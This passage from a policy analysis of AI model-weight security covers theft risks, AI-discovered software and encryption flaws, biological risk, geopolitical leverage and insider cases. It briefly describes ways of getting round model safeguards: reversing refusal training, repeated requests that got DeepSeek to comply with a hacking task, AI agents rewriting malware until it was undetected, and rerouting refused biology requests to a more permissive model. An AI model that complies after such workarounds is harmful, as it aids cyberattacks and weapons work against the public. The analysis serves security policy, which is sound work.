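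Small teams also have little reason to run their own copy of an open-weight model. Sixteen chips cost $1,500 a day, which would buy about 100 million tokens of output from Moonshot at its price of $15 per million. A team that needed fewer tokens a day would usually do better to pay Moonshot.

Removing the safeguards is the easiest part for a thief, who can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. Refusal training stays in the weights, but UK AISI notes that people who hold them can often reverse it easily. One way is to train the model further on examples of it complying, which takes far less computing power than building the model did. In UK AISI's tests, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got it to comply without further training by repeating the request a few times.

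Missing knowledge is a bigger obstacle to a thief than refusals. Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which weakened the model's ability to help with them, and anyone who wanted that ability back would have to teach it to the model. Leading developers mostly rely on refusals and filters, so a model stolen from one of them would usually still have the ability.

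### Finding flaws in software

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company found that the model had discovered critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own. Anthropic instead gave trusted defenders access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair such flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the leading AI companies, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that OpenAI has a comparable programme.

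Experts disagree about how exceptional the model was. UK AISI counted Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, while Meserole argued that both were on trend. One of the testimony's main comparisons uses a software engineering test, on which researchers had forecast a score of 87% by early 2026. Mythos scored 93%, and the other leading models about 80%. This is better evidence of a trend in programming than in hacking, where Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The dispute affects how much warning governments can expect, but it makes little difference to what a thief could do with the stolen model.

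The comparison with GPT-5.5 matters more, because customers could use that model through an ordinary account. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of UK AISI's hardest hacking tasks, and Mythos Preview on 68.6%. Stealing Mythos Preview would therefore have given an attacker roughly what OpenAI was already selling, but without the safeguards. Neither model could break through a simulated industrial control system, which suggests that a thief could not have relied on the stolen model alone to attack a power station.

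A thief who stole a model like Mythos Preview would deprive defenders of their head start in finding and fixing software flaws. Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, show why that head start matters. Security researchers found the flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models and reported them, according to The Next Web. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. Word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, SC Media UK reported, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation.

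Five days is too short to show that the defenders had won, but they had fixes to install. A spy agency that found the same flaws with a stolen model would have told nobody, and website owners might have learned of them only from the attacks. However, the researchers used models from companies that sell access, so an attacker might have found the flaws without stealing anything.

### What attackers do without stealing weights

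Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes attackers who accomplished a lot with Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the company offers to the public. One espionage group, whose methods and targets fit a known Russian state operation, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected its malware, the group's AI agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. One of its automated projects found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month.

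Some attackers did not pay for their access. A lone French-speaking activist used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers to attack European political parties, news media and think tanks for a month. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took similar keys from their victims and used them to attack others. They went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

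These cases show that both a spy agency and a lone activist can automate much of a hacking campaign without stealing a frontier model. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and it can describe only the misuse it noticed, so they are not evidence of how common such attacks are.

| Route | Best model available | What limits the attacker | Can the developer cut them off? |
|---|---|---|---|
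| Ordinary or stolen account | The best public model | Refusals, filters and monitoring | Yes, once it notices, although some return |
| Open-weight model | One some months behind the frontier | Refusals that are easy to remove | No |
| Stolen weights | The company's best model, even if unreleased | The theft itself, then chips and engineers | No |

The main advantage of stolen weights over an account is that the developer can't see how the model is used. Anthropic banned these attackers, used what it learned to improve its safeguards and, where appropriate, passed information to the authorities. It couldn't have done any of this if they had been running their own copy. Open-weight models offer the same privacy, so attackers who already use them would gain only the stolen model's extra ability.

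That extra ability matters little against weak targets. UK AISI and CAISI judged Kimi K3 capable of attacking small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in. On a simulated network that nobody was defending, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Meserole expects small water, energy and healthcare providers and local governments to suffer most, because automation makes it worth attacking targets that skilled hackers used to ignore. Criminals can already automate such attacks without a stolen model.

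Some criminals want the models that companies hold back. One Russian-speaking attacker targeted about 30 AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of gaining access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. Access restrictions can also fail, as they did when contractors misused a key to Mythos Preview.

### Weaknesses in encryption

A cryptographic weakness is most valuable to someone who can keep it secret. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage.

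The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which cryptographers measure in bits. Each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so for a scheme with 128-bit strength, the attack would cut the work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, or by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The discovery did no harm, because nobody was using HAWK yet and its designers withdrew it the next day. A thief with the same model could have kept the attack secret and waited for governments to adopt HAWK, though this would have failed if someone else had found the weakness first.

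Unreleased Claude models found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new quantum-resistant standards. Anthropic published the attack on 30 November. Independent cryptographers noted that it would need far more computing power than older attacks that are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

Two days later, the US government issued a vaguer and potentially more serious warning about AI companies' unpublished discoveries. The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, from the White House cyber office and two security agencies, says the discoveries affect some encryption now in use but pose no immediate, widespread threat. Sabin notes that the NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms, or make clear whether the discoveries went beyond those already public.

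The NSA also told the owners of classified and military systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told them to remove several methods, some of which are widely used to protect websites and software. The agency did not say that anyone had broken or weakened those methods.

Outside experts have tried to work out what the companies found, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their unconfirmed accounts as of 4 December. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that someone had "broken" P-256, an elliptic-curve method used across much of the internet. Cryptographers may call a method broken even when nobody could carry out the attack in practice. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the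 discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

If a model made the undisclosed discoveries, HAWK suggests that repeating them with a stolen copy need not cost much, and a thief could get some idea of where to look from the NSA's list. But weight security alone would not keep the discoveries secret, because a written account of an attack can leak as easily as any other idea.

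A stolen discovery about encryption could also stay useful for longer than one about ordinary software. PHP's developers fixed a flaw with an emergency update, but federal agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption under an order President Trump signed in June, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. New encryption will not protect messages that someone has already recorded. A foreign intelligence service may have years of such recordings, while a criminal group probably has few.

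### Biological weapons

A biological weapon could do far more harm than most cyberattacks, but there is much less evidence that AI helps people make one. Models beat experts on written biology tests, but that is weak evidence that a beginner with a model can do the laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomised trial on the question. Earlier laboratory studies had ten or fewer participants or were short. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use language models and a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled a procedure from virus research. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

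The models made no significant difference to the main result. About 5% of the people with models completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. But only about nine people completed it in total, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though the differences could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

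The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, which are much more capable, or about trained scientists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked.

Newer evaluations are less reassuring, although they measure the models rather than what people achieve with them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic found that its models from that year were clearly too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer say this of its newest models, so it released Claude Fable 5 with filters that block a wide range of biology questions. Failing to rule out a danger justifies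 caution, but it doesn't show that anyone has come close to making a weapon with a model's help.

The five biology cases in Anthropic's threat report involve working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm, and the same work could lead to medicines and vaccines. Three of the cases show what an account allows:

- **A blocked request.** A platform serving virologists in regions where Anthropic offers no service disguised where its traffic came from. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Its operator was back within days of Anthropic's ban.
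- **A weaker assistant.** A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The filters on stronger models confined this work to two of Anthropic's weakest, which helped mainly with routine analysis and planning.
- **A request that looked harmless.** A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

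The bird flu case shows most clearly what theft would add, because a copy of a stronger model's weights would have given that researcher the help that the filters blocked. The poxvirus researcher, who could already use a strong model, would have gained much less from a theft.

Distillation may also get around the filters better than Kimi K3's weak hacking results suggested. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the copied answers contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. The better distillation works, the less a rival developer needs the original weights.

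### Where theft makes the largest difference

Theft makes the most difference when a state steals a model its developer has withheld and secretly uses it to look for software flaws and weaknesses in encryption. The state has the chips to run many copies and the staff to act on what they find. No company would see the state's requests to the model, and the victims might not learn of a flaw for years.

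Even here, the right comparison is with the state's next best model. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency would find 20 usable flaws a year without AI, 50 with an open-weight model and 120 with a stolen one. The theft adds 70 a year, not 100. If open-weight models catch up steadily over seven months, the agency gains about 20 extra flaws in all:

½ × 70 × 7/12 ≈ 20

Twenty secret flaws in the right software could still be very valuable to a spy agency, but one lasting weakness in widely used encryption could be worth more than all of them.

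A criminal group gains less from stolen weights, because it makes much of its money from poorly defended victims, and a rented or downloaded model is often good enough to attack them. A stolen model would help it attack better-defended targets for a few months.

In biology, theft would probably also help a state programme most, since it already has laboratories and trained staff. The worst case, however, is that someone publishes the weights of a model that can guide a small group through making a weapon, because nobody could then withdraw them. Nobody has shown that a current model can give such guidance, and a state would have good reasons not to publish weights it had stolen. But the potential harm is so large that even a small chance of it could justify protecting such a model from criminals and careless insiders.

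### Whether defenders catch up in a slower world

Slower progress gives defenders more time to fix the flaws each model finds. For example, if each new generation of models can find 1,000 flaws that earlier ones missed, and defenders with the same model fix 100 a month, they need ten months to fix them all.

| New generation | Flaws fixed before the next one | Flaws left over |
|---|---|---|
| Every 6 months | 600 | 400 |
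| Every 12 months | 1,000, with two months to spare | 0 |

At the faster pace, the backlog grows by 400 with every generation. At the slower pace, defenders clear it after ten months, and a stolen copy that finds only the same flaws is then no longer useful for this purpose.

Defenders gain this extra time only if progress slows. If the leading companies slow down but open-weight developers do not, fewer new flaws appear, but defenders also have a shorter head start. UK AISI already calls open-weight models' current lag in hacking a short window to prepare.

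Defenders also have to install the repairs. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest the immediate problem may be that AI finds ordinary flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A hospital that takes two years to update its computers remains vulnerable to old attacks no matter how slowly AI improves.

New encryption and biological defences take longer to put in place. A stall would make a new encryption method less likely to fail while engineers are still installing it, but installation would take years anyway. A software update can't protect people from a dangerous virus, and the biological defences that Toner proposes take time and public money. A stall therefore reduces the biological danger only if governments use it to prepare.

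## Whether secure weights give a state leverage

A government may also want its country's AI companies to protect their weights from theft because it hopes to gain influence over other governments. The supposed benefits are a military and intelligence lead, the power to grant or refuse allies and customers access to the models, and a stronger position in negotiations. Fast automated research would increase all three. If research automation stalls, a country with secure weights still has something others want, but only until they can get an equivalent elsewhere.

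### A lead of several months

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, because authoritarian governments would otherwise shape its rules and use the best models for automated repression. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, describe two levels of military lead that a country might gain. At the lower level, "subnuclear dominance", it might have a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's critical infrastructure. At the higher level, a "strategic monopoly", it could also defeat the rival's nuclear deterrent, perhaps by finding all its missile submarines.

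The main route they describe to a monopoly is automated research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if progress sped up only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, says the fundamental question is whether full automation would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. A stall rules out a decisive lead, at least by this route.

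Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the remaining lead is six to nine months. An intelligence agency can use that lead well because it can start looking for software flaws soon after it gets a model. Armed forces take longer to put a model to use. Suppose one country gets a model eight months before its rival but needs 36 months to build it into its weapons, while the rival needs 24. The rival's weapons will be ready 8 + 24 = 32 months after the leader gets its model, four months before the leader's own weapons. The intelligence advantage therefore survives a stall better than the military one.

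### Stolen weights on scarce chips

A state that steals a model still needs chips to run it, and China has far fewer than the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. It estimates Horinger's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and its number of chips from Huawei's sales. It estimates that Horinger has about 105,000 working Ascend 910C chips, each with about 0.76 times the performance of Nvidia's H100, and 8,000 chips of an older type, which together equal about 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power, equal to roughly 1.1 million H100s.

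The estimate for Horinger has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has 3% to 12% of its capacity. Comparing these two sites exaggerates the national gap, which Dan Wang puts at roughly seven to one.

A chip shortage affects training a model differently from running it. Suppose Colossus 2 could train a certain model in three months, and running one copy efficiently takes the equivalent of 64 H100s.

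| | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Time to train the model | 3 months | 3 × 14 = 42 months |
| Copies it could run at once | About 17,700 | About 1,270 |

Stealing the model would save a thief with only Horinger's chips three and a half years of the site's computing time, compared with three months for a thief with Colossus 2. A shortage of chips therefore makes theft more attractive, but it also makes the stolen model less useful, because the thief can run only a fourteenth as many copies.

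In practice, a state would not take 42 months, because it could combine several sites, rent chips abroad or wait for cheaper training methods. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the computing power of a single project is what counts, so China could catch up by pooling its chips better than the United States does. A stolen model needs less pooling, because separate copies can run in separate data centres, but it does need engineers who can adapt it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

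The 1,270 copies would be plenty for espionage. Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK used only about $100,000 of computing, and even a small share of Horinger could support many such projects. But the same copies could do little of a large economy's work. Chip controls therefore limit a stolen model's economic value much more than its value for espionage, and they cannot replace weight security against a foreign spy agency.

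Selling more chips to China would reduce its developers' need to steal models but increase what they could do with a stolen one. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. China is unlikely to make up the difference alone. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. High-speed memory is one bottleneck, but Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

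American policy could considerably change the gap in computing power during a long stall. Under a permissive policy, Rhodium Group expects the American advantage over all the computing power available to Chinese firms to shrink from 7 times in 2027 to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. Under strict controls, the advantage would be between 5 and 17 times in 2030, depending mostly on Chinese chip production. A model stolen in 2030 could be much more useful to China under the permissive policy than under strict controls.

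### What survives of *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks and colleagues want weights secured well enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who would publish a model for ideological reasons, but not every state. This corresponds roughly to SL3. They call this nonproliferation and compare it with efforts to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. They argue that attackers have the advantage in some fields. A new virus can spread before anyone develops a treatment, and power and water companies may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years. They conclude that governments must restrict access to models that could help with such attacks, by guarding the weights, tracking advanced chips and requiring safeguards.

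They think keeping weights from a superpower is implausible. Doing so might take years of extreme effort and force companies to move staff to an isolated site. It would also drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They think a public release may be far worse than theft by a rival state, because terrorists are much more likely than states to use a biological weapon.

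The case for nonproliferation still holds if AI research automation stalls, because a model that can guide someone through making a virus is dangerous whether or not it can do AI research. But tracking chips would help less than the comparison with uranium suggests, because a small team could run a model the size of Kimi K3 on 16 rented chips, and a government could hardly treat every rental of that size as suspicious. Most of the protection would have to come from guarding the weights and preparing for biological attacks.

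The strategy's other main element, deterrence, depends much more on automated research. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that countries would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed about to give that rival a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The moves they list escalate from spying to stealing weights, disrupting training runs and attacking data centres with missiles. A state might risk war to prevent a rival's permanent dominance, but it would hardly do so to remove an eight-month lead.

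A stall also weakens one of their objections to stronger security, that an isolated, heavily guarded project would look like a bid for dominance and provoke an attack. If nobody expected AI research to accelerate, the same project would look more like an ordinary defence laboratory. Their objections about cost and talent would remain.

Even if companies cannot make theft impossible, a government could threaten to punish it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and elsewhere what would most improve AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging important AI systems first in importance. But a government can punish a theft only if it notices the theft and can tell who was responsible, and it may be unable to do either if a spy agency uses the stolen model quietly.

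### Advantage from using AI

If models improve slowly, a country may gain more from using them widely than from owning the best one. China's government seems to have chosen this course. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers were trying to put AI to use rather than build AGI (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress partly to this policy and partly to constraints on the industry. A country short of chips has an obvious reason to play down the frontier, but the choice could still be a good one if AI research automation stalls.

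American companies' choices offer some evidence that the lead of the best American models is often not worth the extra price. These companies can buy those models, yet The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two House committees had found startups and large companies adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs' examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July an association writing for 179 founders and companies asked the government to preserve access to open models from anywhere in the world.

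There is less evidence about China's influence. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the Chinese government objects, and the productivity gains go to the company. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help these models spread, so American firms also earn some of the money. China may gain influence over technical standards, and could later withhold new versions from companies that rely on its models. The chairs of the two committees warned that removing the models would take years.

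If adoption matters most, stolen weights add little to a country's economic strength. A Chinese company that openly sold a copy of an American model would risk sanctions and lawsuits, and thousands of customers could examine the model for evidence of theft. The company could instead use the copy secretly to help train its own model, but it would still have to persuade businesses to change how they work. The advantage would go to countries with enough chips, electricity and skilled staff to use whatever models they had.

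Spying and codebreaking are the main exception, because one agency can benefit from a slightly better model without the rest of the economy adopting it. So the adoption argument weakens the economic case for protecting weights from states but has little effect on the intelligence case.

### Access as leverage over allies

A government can use a model's secrecy to influence other countries only if its companies still have the model and others want to use it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), an American think tank, recommended making the United States the preferred AI partner of undecided countries, partly by giving them access to useful applications so that they would see less need for their own frontier computing. It hoped this would draw them closer to Washington.

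This form of leverage doesn't require automated research, and the United States used it in June 2026 with its licensing order on Anthropic's two best models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that two weeks later the government exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. International access to the other model resumed on 1 July. A government that can restore access selectively can ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates had already accepted limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for an agreement on a very large AI campus, although that deal depended on American chips as well as models.

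Losing access to the models harms a country in several ways. Businesses that had built the models into their work stopped in the middle of tasks. A longer ban would make these businesses less productive than foreign competitors, and might leave hospitals and power companies with weaker tools than the people attacking their networks.

Using this leverage also encourages other countries to escape it. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that Washington might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny civilians its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Few countries could afford to train a frontier model, but many could keep copies of open-weight models and run them in their own data centres. Woodward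 and Rogoyski estimate that doing this for government and essential services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

That alternative limits what the United States can demand, because the United States can threaten to take away only the difference between its best model and the best one a country can download. If open-weight developers caught up during a stall, the threat would lose most of its force even if nobody stole any weights.

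If China stole the weights, the United States would not necessarily lose its leverage, because China would also need spare chips to serve the countries that Washington had refused. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei cannot yet meet demand at home. A public leak would do more damage, since any government with a few servers could then run the model itself. For preserving leverage, stopping criminals and insiders from publishing weights may be more important than stopping a foreign spy agency from stealing them.

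### Bargaining and verified custody

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead over China, partly to increase American leverage in international negotiations. The possibility of theft weakens that leverage because a country will concede less for something it might steal. Suppose a rival values access to a model at $10 billion and has a 30% chance of stealing it. Paying for access helps only in the other 70% of cases, so the rival should offer at most $7 billion in money or concessions. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 5%, that maximum rises to $9.5 billion.

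If an open-weight model would give the rival 80% of the benefit, the frontier model is worth only an extra $2 billion. The same improvement in security then raises the highest offer from $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion. Better security still helps the negotiator, but it adds $500 million of bargaining power instead of $2.5 billion.

A stall also gives states less to negotiate about. Noahpinion argues for diplomacy because of the risks of automated AI research, but a promise to slow such research would achieve little if automation isn't speeding up progress. Rivals would still have reasons to agree on other limits, such as Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal never to publish a model with expert-level knowledge of viruses.

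Before trusting such an agreement, each side might want proof that the other keeps its dangerous models secure. A tamper-resistant device might help by holding the weights and letting people use the model without copying it. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked developing such a device eighth in importance. Inspectors could check that the device was intact, but each country would have to trust hardware that its rival might have designed.

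The device would also prove only that the declared copy was safe, so it could support a country's promise to guard that copy but not a promise that it has no others. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, but if a country secretly copied its weights before sealing them in the device, nothing would be missing.

Chips are easier to count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules for frontier AI, which would give governments a reason to join. To look for secret training runs, auditors could send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late answer would suggest that a chip was busy with undeclared work, without revealing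 what the work was. Checking whether someone was running a stolen model would be harder, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

Belfield's plan assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if that stopped, or if developers found ways to train frontier models with far fewer chips. If a stall happened because more computing power no longer produced better models, access to the newest chips would be a weaker reward for joining.

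An agreement on minimum security would need less inspection. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons, because a theft by terrorists would have endangered both countries. Hendrycks and colleagues use this precedent to argue for cooperation with China on tracking chips, and it applies at least as well to weights. Neither government would want terrorists to get a model that could help them make a virus, whichever country had built it. The two governments could exchange advice on vetting staff and detecting leaks without revealing the weights, and each would have reason to protect even the copies it had not declared.

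## Theft and misuse by insiders

The two best-known leaks of model weights came from copies that Meta and Mistral had already given to outsiders, so no one had to break into either company. Insiders, whether employees, contractors or partners, start with access that a hacker may spend months trying to get. They also know which files matter, and their activity can look like ordinary work. RAND designed SL3 partly to stop insiders.

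The harm depends partly on the insider's motive. An agent working for a state would probably pass on a model quietly and stay in the job to take the next one. Someone who needs money may sell to whoever pays. A government can coerce an employee by threatening relatives at home. A person who believes everyone should have the model may publish it, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. The threat of prison might stop someone selling for money but would have less effect on someone acting on that belief or on an agent who plans to leave the country.

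Insiders can also misuse a model without copying it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the models that companies use internally, says that developers keep some versions without safeguards, for use in safety tests, and others with extra training in dangerous skills. An employee with access to one of these has much of what a thief would have. At a company that spent $10 billion a year on computing, a secret project that cost $100,000, as the attack on HAWK did, would add 0.001% to the bill. Limits on moving weights out of the building would not stop such a project, although the company could cut off the employee's access once it noticed.

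### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* divided insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. Sophisticated insiders had lasting access or could request temporary access. Basic insiders, such as salespeople or engineers on unrelated products, had no lasting access and could not request temporary access. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard to cover only basic insiders.

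A critic of Anthropic took the definition of "sophisticated insiders" literally, so that it would include data-centre managers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft who can access machines that process Anthropic's weights. On that reading, Anthropic's protections would not guard against many people at other companies, some of them competitors, and Anthropic would not have made that obvious.

An Anthropic employee replied that the term referred to people with *authorised* access to the weights, but could not find out why the policy used broader wording. On this reading, technicians who have physical access to a server but no permission to use the weights are basic insiders, and the standard requires strong protection against them. The employee had the impression that Anthropic had that protection, but did not know in detail how the company had checked its partners' controls.

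The critic answered that this reading probably put Anthropic in breach of its own standard, because a moderately skilled team could extract the weights if it had unlimited access to the hardware and some help from executives in avoiding supervision. Another participant objected that standing next to a server does not give anyone access to the data on it. Amazon designs its servers so that none of its staff can read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that design.

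The critic has the better argument about the wording, though it is less clear whether Anthropic broke its standard. The attack seems possible because commercial chips do not yet fully protect a model from someone who tampers with them. But it would take equipment, accomplices and time with a running server, and nobody has shown that a partner's staff could do it unnoticed.

The accusation has mattered less since February 2026, when Anthropic began basing its policy on the protections it already has. But the definition is still important because its August *Risk Report* again excludes sophisticated insiders.

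### Three cases from 2026

Courts and companies dealt with three notable insider cases in 2026. Nobody has reported that weights were taken in any of them.

In April, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic gained access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The contractors had used models outside their assigned work, and Mythos Preview was running without the filters that block dangerous biology requests.

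The Next Web also describes a much larger failure on the same platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on requests from about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording suspicious requests. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

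Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, took documents from the company but not model weights. He began stealing three years later, while a new Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he took thousands of confidential pages, including information about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models.

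In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, Miller (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

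On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. The case has not reached a verdict, and the charge concerns intercepting conversations, not model weights.

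Prosecutors also accuse Alfozan of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). They allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). A court released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors planned to ask a judge on 3 December to return him to custody.

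These cases are weak evidence of how often insiders steal, because a careful thief would not appear in court records, but they are better evidence of how much ordinary staff can access. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding still left with thousands of pages. The ruling suggests that prosecutors may struggle to prove that an insider was working for a state, even when a foreign company was courting him.

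### Recruits from the intelligence agencies

AI companies have hired people with espionage experience to help them find insider threats. According to Constantin's summary of a November 2026 *Financial Times* report, Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's recruits from the CIA join a security operation led by Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and joined the company in August 2025. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025, and one of its members, David Cohen, was twice deputy director of the CIA.

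Before its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure its employees.

Former intelligence officers know how spies recruit people and which warning signs to look for, and few software companies have that knowledge. But a company lacks a government's legal powers to investigate its staff, and even agencies with those powers have suffered severe breaches. Hiring former intelligence officers may also make some employees uneasy. An engineer from China or Saudi Arabia, for example, might reasonably wonder whether a new colleague from the CIA suspects them.

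### Defences and their human cost

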